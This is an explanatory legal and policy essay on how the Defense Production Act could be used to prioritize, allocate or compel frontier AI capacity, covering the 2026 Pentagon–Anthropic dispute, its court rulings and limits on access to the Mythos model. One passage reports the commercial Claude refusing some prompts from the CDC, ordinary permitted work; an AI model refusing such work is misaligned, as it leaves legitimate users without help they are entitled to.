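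The rating does not cover everything the developer needs. The Energy Department runs a separate priority system for energy, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) presentation. A company also needs special permission to use a rating for production equipment, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) defines as capital equipment that costs at least $2,500, should last more than a year and is used to make materials or provide services. AI servers fit that description, so a developer would need permission to use its rating to buy chips, but not to rent them.

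### What a rated order would do to a developer

Suppose a developer can run 2,000 instances and has sold 1,900 of them to commercial customers. The Pentagon places a DO order for 500. The developer has 100 instances free and must take the other 400 from its customers, who lose about 21% of what they bought. If it can bring enough new chips into service before the delivery date, the customers need not lose any capacity, because the regulation requires rescheduling only when the supplier could not otherwise deliver on time.

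The developer largely decides who loses service. It could slow service for everyone by a fifth, or cut off its cheapest subscriptions and protect its biggest contracts. Legally, a bank that has paid for reserved capacity has no better claim against a rated order than a student with a monthly subscription, since neither customer's order is rated. The bank would probably keep its service anyway, because the developer would not want to lose the bank as a customer.

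The developer could also spare its customers by using its research chips. If these could run another 6,000 instances, it could supply the missing 400 by giving up about 7% of its research capacity. A rated order for 500 instances may therefore hurt the public or delay the next model, depending on whether the developer values serving customers or research more.

A factory that delays a civilian order can usually fill it later. Some AI work, such as summarizing an archive overnight, can also wait. But a hospital that needs an answer immediately gets little from capacity that frees up hours later, so the 21% figure is too low a measure of the harm to some customers and too high for others.

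If another agency already holds 300 of the 1,900 instances under an earlier DO order, the new order for 500 cannot displace it. The 400 instances must then come from the 1,600 that commercial customers hold, so those customers lose 25% of their capacity. The developer could not fill a DO order for 1,800 even by cutting off every commercial customer, because only 1,700 instances would be available. A DX order for 1,800 could take the last 100 from the other agency. If every agency wanted human-level AI at once, DO ratings would do little to settle who got it, and the government would have to rank its own programs.

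An agency also may not use a rated order to obtain more than it needs, or to obtain it sooner than needed. For example, the Pentagon could not legally order 500 instances just to keep them from others or to hold them on standby.

#### Penalties and customers' claims

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the risk of prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the court risks much larger penalties.

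Under section 707 of the Act, a supplier's other customers cannot recover damages for losses that result directly or indirectly from its compliance with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the late 1960s, McDonnell Douglas delivered many airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because its suppliers were busy with military orders for the Vietnam War. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976 and held that the Act could excuse delays even when the government had asked for priority informally.

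Customers who lost the 400 instances would therefore have little chance of winning damages. They could still move to a rival, and the Act does not compensate the developer for the lost business. The developer also could not use an order for 500 instances to excuse a failure to deliver 800.

### Whether inference is a service or a material

Inference looks like a service, because the developer's computers do work at a customer's request. The Act's definition of services includes any effort that a national defense program needs. The 2016 regulation's definition covered any "technical information, process, or service". The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that definition in 2024, but added separate definitions of materials, services and facilities to match the Act. A developer that sells inference to the public would probably lose an argument that Title I does not cover it.

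A developer might instead claim to be exempt as a communications provider, because the regulation excludes some communications services that have their own emergency rules. This argument seems weak, since the model does much more than carry messages.

The distinction between a service and a material matters more if the government wants to control the whole market. Under the Act's text on govinfo, the president must make two findings before using Title I to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

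Summaries differ on when these findings are necessary. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes them in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) as a condition for any use of Title I. The law's wording is narrower, and in practice presidents do not make two findings for each of 300,000 orders a year. A rated order for 500 instances should not need the findings, because the developer can still sell the rest to anyone. A plan that told every developer which industries could buy inference would need them, at least if inference counts as a material.

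If inference is only a service, the government could argue that it may ration the civilian market without making either finding, because the condition mentions only materials. The developers' best reply would be that the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, and that inference is ancillary to chips. A memorandum President Biden issued during the 2022 infant formula shortage gives this reply some support. As reproduced in the U.S. Code, it authorized control over the civilian distribution of "such materials (including applicable services)".

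No court seems to have settled the point. A careful administration would make the findings, which would not be difficult in a real shortage of human-level AI. Scarcity would be obvious, and taking most of the capacity of the only suitable model would disrupt the civilian market.

### How allocation would work

A rated order gives one purchase priority over others. An allocation order controls the supply itself, and the 2016 regulation describes three kinds of action that could be used on the developer with 2,000 instances:

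- **Set-aside:** The developer must keep 500 instances available for rated orders that have not yet arrived. This gives the government the standby capacity that a rated order cannot.
- **Directive:** The developer must do something or stop doing it, such as suspending video generation for a month.
- **Allotment:** The government limits how much capacity may go to a particular use, such as 200 instances for advertising.

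The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) introduced standards for these orders. Under these standards, the government should use allocation only if priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would seriously disrupt the economy for a long time. It should also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not ration at the retail level. Those limits would protect a developer from losing far more of its business than its rivals. They would help much less if only one company had a human-level system, because no other supplier could share the burden.

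### How the government has used these powers

Allocation was central to the Korean War economy. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, officials divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian programs each quarter, and manufacturers needed an allotment to get the metal. The government could try something similar with chip-hours, but a chip-hour is much harder to define than a ton of steel. The number of tokens a chip produces depends heavily on the length of the requests, so officials would have to allot chip time instead of tokens and keep up with rapid changes in what the chips could do.

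The government ended the plan in 1953 and has rarely used allocation since the Cold War. It did so in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks, gloves and some other protective equipment to keep them for domestic use.

Priority orders have been much more common, and have covered more than weapons. In January 2001, the government used the Act to make natural gas companies keep supplying a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. In April 2020, the health department placed a rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, worth about $489 million. During the infant formula shortage, the government gave manufacturers priority for ingredients and other supplies.

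A case from the vaccine program is closer to AI because the scarce resource was factory time. Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, a drug for a disease that damages the eyes, and paid the contract manufacturer Catalent to make it. In December 2020, Horizon announced that government orders for COVID-19 vaccines had taken Catalent's production slots. Patients went without new supplies of the drug for months. The vaccine orders may well have been justified, but the people who lost out had no part in the decision, and the customers who lost 400 instances probably wouldn't either.

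Most rated orders cause little disruption. The Pentagon puts a DO rating on many ordinary contracts, and suppliers often meet the delivery dates without delaying other customers' orders. Some of its agreements with AI developers could already carry a rating, although none of the public announcements mention one. A rating would be easy for the Pentagon to include and would matter only when chips ran short.

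### The 2023 reporting requirement

In October 2023, President Biden used another part of the Act, Title VII, to order companies to report on large AI models. Title VII allows the government to collect information about industry. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers had to report how they trained and protected such models and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

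In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Critics argued that Congress intended the Act to increase production in emergencies, not to regulate a new technology in peacetime. Supporters thought the government could not protect national security without knowing what the models could do and who had them. The reports on computing clusters would have been particularly useful for a priority system, because an official who wants 5,000 instances first has to know which companies have the chips. Without regular reports, that official may have to rely on the companies' own estimates during a crisis.

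### Expiry and extension

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The temporary provisions lapsed in October 2025. Congress restored them in November, extending them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30.

The latest extension, part of the stopgap spending bill H.R. 6500, moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026, according to an August draft of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The APPA, an association of public electric utilities, reported that the House passed the bill 370 to 48 and the Senate 90 to 6. The president signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of December 5, there was no sign of a further extension.

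After a lapse, the government could no longer use Title I to force a developer to accept a new order. Suppliers would still have to honor contracts they had already signed, and section 707, which protects them from customers' claims, is permanent.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government might have a partial substitute in the Selective Service Act, the law best known for the military draft. The Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole of the Gulf War, and in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush delegated similar priority powers under the Selective Service Act. Those powers cover articles and materials for the armed forces, so they would be a doubtful basis for ordering inference and would not help most civilian agencies.

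### The proposed reform

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031 and change some of its powers. The U.S. House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that no one had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

The bill's text appears to add the emergency condition only to the subsection on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, not to ordinary rated orders. The research service reads the bill more broadly, as limiting all use of Title I to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters or public health emergencies. Under the narrower reading, the Pentagon could still order 500 instances from a developer in peacetime. Officials would need a declared emergency as well as the two findings to decide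 how all developers divided their capacity among civilian users, again assuming that inference counts as a material.

The main restriction on ordinary rated orders would come from deleting "or appropriate", so that a contract would have to be "necessary" to promote the national defense. This might help a developer challenge an order if the agency could do the same work with a cheaper model, but courts usually defer to the president on defense needs. The maximum fine would rise to $100,000, which is still small for these companies. Officials could also waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies, which could weaken some of the procedural protections described above if AI qualified.

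The government could control the civilian market for no more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. That would seriously limit its control of steel or oil, but perhaps not of AI, where the worst of a shortage could be over before the authority expired.

Even the stricter reading of the bill would give developers only modest protection. A president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first, and dozens of such declarations are already in force. The government would have to show that it was using Title I to address the declared emergency, but a president who believed that a rival country would soon gain a decisive advantage from human-level AI could easily describe that as an emergency.

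## Compelled terms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over contract terms, not a shortage of capacity. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying its model, Claude, but its contract ruled out two uses that the Pentagon wanted to keep available. The Pentagon never issued an order under the Act and instead excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

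### The two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

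These usage restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions when it gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025.

In the fall of 2025, while the two sides were discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

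On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. A memorandum on AI strategy required officials to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days.

### The ultimatum and the exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

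Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

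About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent Anthropic most of its computing power. Such a ban could stop a developer from running its models even if the government seized no data centers. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban.

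On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer soon gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft contract.

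### How other developers responded

Anthropic was nearly alone in refusing. By February 25 other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic.

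Some people in the industry supported Anthropic in court. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared the same treatment.

OpenAI's agreement makes the Pentagon's position harder to interpret because it states limits on autonomous weapons and includes OpenAI's own checks on military use. Anthropic's contract had stricter wording, but Anthropic had much less technical control. The Pentagon may have cared mostly about who decides disputed uses, or the personal and political quarrel with Anthropic may have mattered more than the wording.

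### The case against a vendor's veto

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should determine how the military fights, "not unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and on this view a company that adds its own limits makes public policy without answering to voters. If every supplier did so, the military would have to plan operations around several companies' policies. After Lin ruled for Anthropic, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

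Michael also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the executive's questions as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

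The evidence that Anthropic could suddenly shut down the Pentagon's models is weak. Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on that argument during the case. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

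The argument about public accountability does not depend on a hidden switch, and I find no answer to it in the technical evidence.

It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic and Lin both accepted it could do. It is a much weaker reason for a ban on unrelated agencies, or for an order forcing Anthropic to sell on terms it had refused.

### The court cases

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, heard the rest of the dispute and blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation challenged there. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial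 management of how the military obtains AI during a war.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is neither sabotage nor subversion. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" counted against the government, as did Michael's friendly email the day after the designation. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude.

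The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, the majority gave both verbs neutral dictionary meanings. It read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling skillfully and "deny" as declining to grant. On that reading, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas also saw a danger to operations, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

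Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and hostile because the same list of verbs includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history also supports a narrower reading. Henderson's reading seems more natural. Almost every software company controls what its product does and prohibits some uses, so the majority's definition could cover most of the industry.

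The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had substantially motivated the government, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term.

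For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling, which blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's commercial boycott, also remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

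### Same product or new product

None of these rulings settles what would have happened if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the question the day after the threat, drawing on work by James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces.

The Pentagon's power to jump the queue was not in dispute. If it had placed a rated order for 500 instances of Claude, it would have received them ahead of other customers, with the usage policy still attached. To remove the policy, it would have needed the Act's broader powers to make a company accept a contract or to allocate its services. Rozenshtein's argument about those powers has three steps:

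1. The government can compel a company to supply a product that it already sells.
2. The Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to supply a product that it does not sell.
3. The strength of an order for Claude without restrictions therefore depends on whether that is the product Anthropic already sells.

Officials have disputed the second step. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both held that the government can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily produce. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it intended to grant that power. The regulation's exception for items a supplier does not sell partly supports Baker, though the Commerce Department can override that exception.

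#### The government's case

On the third step, the government would argue that Claude is the same model with or without a usage policy, because its parameters do not change and Anthropic would not have to build anything. The facts in Lin's order support this argument. The two restrictions were not technically implemented in Claude Gov, so removing them would change only the contract terms.

The government could also rely on the allocation clause, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. A demand to allow all lawful uses looks like such a condition. Rozenshtein says the breadth of this language arguably favors the government, although he cites the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

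#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that no customer can buy Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the government would be ordering something the company has never sold.

Anthropic might also have a defense if a court treated the restrictions as mere terms. The regulation lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The two restrictions had applied to the Pentagon from the start, so they were well established. But a court might decide that the phrase covers terms like price and delivery, not how the buyer uses the product. The Commerce Department could override this ground for refusal too.

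Anthropic could invoke the major questions doctrine against the allocation clause. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would probably help Anthropic less than it helped the tariffs' challengers, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act precisely to let the president direct industry.

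A better reply may be that allocation is for dividing up a scarce supply. Claude was not scarce for the Pentagon in February, and Hegseth had just told Amodei that he had many other vendors. A court that accepted this argument would read "conditions" as terms on how a supplier shares out its services, and would not let the government use the word to rewrite any contract it disliked. Anthropic could not make this argument in a real shortage of human-level AI.

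### Forced retraining

Deleting two clauses from the contract might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and a model can still refuse them when the contract allows them. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. If Amodei was right about Claude's limits, new terms also would not have made it reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to retrain the model to change its behavior.

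The government would have a weaker case for ordering retraining, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It could point out that the Act defines services to include developing a critical technology item. But it could not make Anthropic's engineers stay to do the work, and officials would probably struggle to prove that a reluctant team had done it badly.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The Defense Production Act explicitly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. Rozenshtein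 thinks courts might still hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

Retraining would also raise a First Amendment question that no court has settled. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to train Claude to stop refusing mass surveillance work would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic content selection is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government could reply that it is buying a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake the output of a classified military system for Anthropic's opinions.

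Anthropic's victory before Lin would not help it much on this question, because Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for speaking in public. If the government issued an order without angry posts about "Leftwing nut jobs", there would be little evidence of retaliation, and Anthropic would have to argue that the order itself compelled speech.

### A threat without an order

If the Pentagon had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest to avoid criminal penalties and asked a judge to suspend the order within days. But as Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. Baker had already observed that the government can sometimes get its way in consultations because it has a power it could use.

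Anthropic refused two days after Hegseth's threat. The threat's effect on other developers is difficult to judge. Several had accepted the Pentagon's terms before he made it, so they must have had other reasons. The companies that signed later had seen the consequences of refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and Lin concluded that the government meant to make a public example of the company. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

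While the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, exclusion is probably a more useful threat for the Pentagon than the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon has used exclusion once and successfully defended it on appeal, but no one knows whether a court would uphold an order under the Act that compelled a company to accept terms.

### A supplier both dangerous and essential

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because an order under the Defense Production Act would have implied that the military needed Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

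The two positions are compatible, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. Michael had worried about this when Claude had no rival on classified networks. But a government that really expected sabotage would probably not have kept the software running for another six months or told the company that a new contract was close. By April, soon after calling Anthropic a threat, officials were discussing with the company possible uses for its newest model, Mythos.

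The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still get similar models from other developers on terms it liked. If only one developer had a human-level system, excluding it would leave the military with nothing comparable. The government would then have a much stronger reason to compel the developer, and the developer would have more power to insist on its terms.

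## Limiting who else may use a model

A state can also gain from a model by keeping others from using it. This can protect the state's capacity if those users would have competed for the same chips. It can also protect an advantage. For example, a model that finds software flaws is worth more to an intelligence agency, and less to the country's enemies, when few people can use it.

The US government limited access to frontier models several times between April and August 2026, sometimes by order and sometimes by request. As far as is publicly known, none of these steps gave the government a fixed number of instances.

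| 2026 | What the government did | What it claimed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations its Mythos model | Exclusivity and, reportedly, protection of its own capacity | None cited |
| June 2 | Issued Executive Order 14409 | Time: up to 30 days of early access, and a say in who comes next | The developer's consent |
| June 12 | Barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Exclusion of foreign users | Export control law |
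| June 26 | Asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a few partners first | A temporary limit on other users | None cited |
| July | Reportedly began to take over the choice of early users | Control of the guest list | None made public |
| August | Settled a framework for reviewing new models | Time, and limits on other people's use during the review | The developer's consent |

### The Mythos dispute

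Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and held it back from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. In testing, the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them.

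Several federal agencies also wanted the model, and by mid-April they had asked the White House budget office whether they could use it despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of the month, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend government networks, was using it.

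Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organizations, for a total of about 120, and the White House told the company it disagreed. *The Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the objection, also reported that officials doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without harming the government's use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, a summary of the *Journal*'s report, names Trump's AI adviser David Sacks among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the chips would take time to arrive.

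#### How far the evidence goes

If the report is right, this is the closest the US government is known to have come to prioritizing its own use of a frontier model over that of commercial customers because of a chip shortage. The objection itself is well supported. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* cites an administration official for it, though the official is anonymous.

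The White House's reason for opposing the plan is less well established than its opposition. The official Lowenkron and Anderson cited confirmed only the opposition, and they relied on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources for the worry about computing power. *The White House opposes the plan to expand the user base* (GMT8 Press, 2026), a short news summary, attributes the worry to a single source, who was describing "some" White House officials. It reports that the reason officials gave Anthropic was security. In its statement to the *Journal*, the White House mentioned only balancing innovation and security. Some officials probably did worry about capacity, but there is little evidence that this decided the matter.

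An Anthropic spokesperson denied the problem, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. A company that wants more customers would say that whether or not it was true, but it could have been true even if the officials were right to worry.

Suppose Anthropic had set aside enough chips to run 1,000 instances of Mythos, and each organization, including the NSA, wanted 15 at busy times. Fifty organizations would want 750, which would fit. With 120 organizations, the total would rise to 1,800. If Anthropic treated them all alike, each would get about 8, and the NSA would lose nearly half its capacity. But Anthropic could have prevented that by moving chips from its other models, in which case the shortage would have resulted from how it chose to allocate chips rather than from a hard limit on compute.

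Anthropic could also have served the NSA first. The NSA's 15 instances are 1.5% of the 1,000, so the other 119 organizations would barely have noticed. Turning away 70 organizations to protect 15 instances is a very wasteful way to get priority. It makes sense if the government expected to need several hundred instances itself, or if it had other reasons for wanting few people to have the model.

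Another reason to limit access was the risk of unauthorized use. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a small group in a private online forum got into it without permission, and every new organization adds accounts that someone might steal. But a water company without the model has to wait for others to find the flaws in its software. An intelligence agency may want fewer organizations looking for flaws, because it can use an unknown flaw for spying only until somebody fixes it, and Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in their first weeks. None of the reports attribute that motive to the officials involved. The first 50 organizations kept their access, so The Next Web goes too far in suggesting that the government had apparently tried to monopolize Mythos.

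#### How it ended

On June 2 Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organizations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organizations came from more than 15 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them.

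The expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with the US government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Neither side explained what had changed. The White House had cited no law, so Anthropic was presumably free to ignore the objection, but the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and hoping to win back federal customers. The objection delayed the expansion by about five weeks and may have influenced the list of new partners.

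The outcome counts somewhat against capacity as the main concern. If 70 more organizations would have crowded out the NSA in April, 150 should have crowded it out even more in June, unless Anthropic had obtained many more chips or promised the government a protected share. Such a promise might not be public. The new partners also had to meet security requirements before starting, so the load would have grown gradually.

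### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. A draft in May had asked for new models 90 days before their public release, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Trump called off the signing at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, and later signed a narrower order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

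The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. **Benchmarking:** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
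2. **Designation:** A developer can ask whether a model it is working on will qualify. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. **Early access:** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Choice of partners:** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

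Developers can decline to take part. The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that the order invokes no statute that would support such a requirement, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without a plausible legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified a risk that major developers would stay out, leaving gaps in the government's knowledge.

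The order gives the government a 30-day head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so for a model like Mythos, 30 days would be between a twelfth and a sixth of the period in which the capability was rare. That may be enough to test a model and fix the most important government systems. But the order does not set how many instances the government may run during that time, and it leaves the developer's restrictions on use in place.

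The public might wait much longer than 30 days. The early access period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have it before the public does.

Other provisions widen access. The order tells officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The memorandum sets this as a goal but doesn't specify an amount of capacity.

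### The ban on foreign users

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This also cut off Americans, including the companies that were using Mythos to defend American networks.

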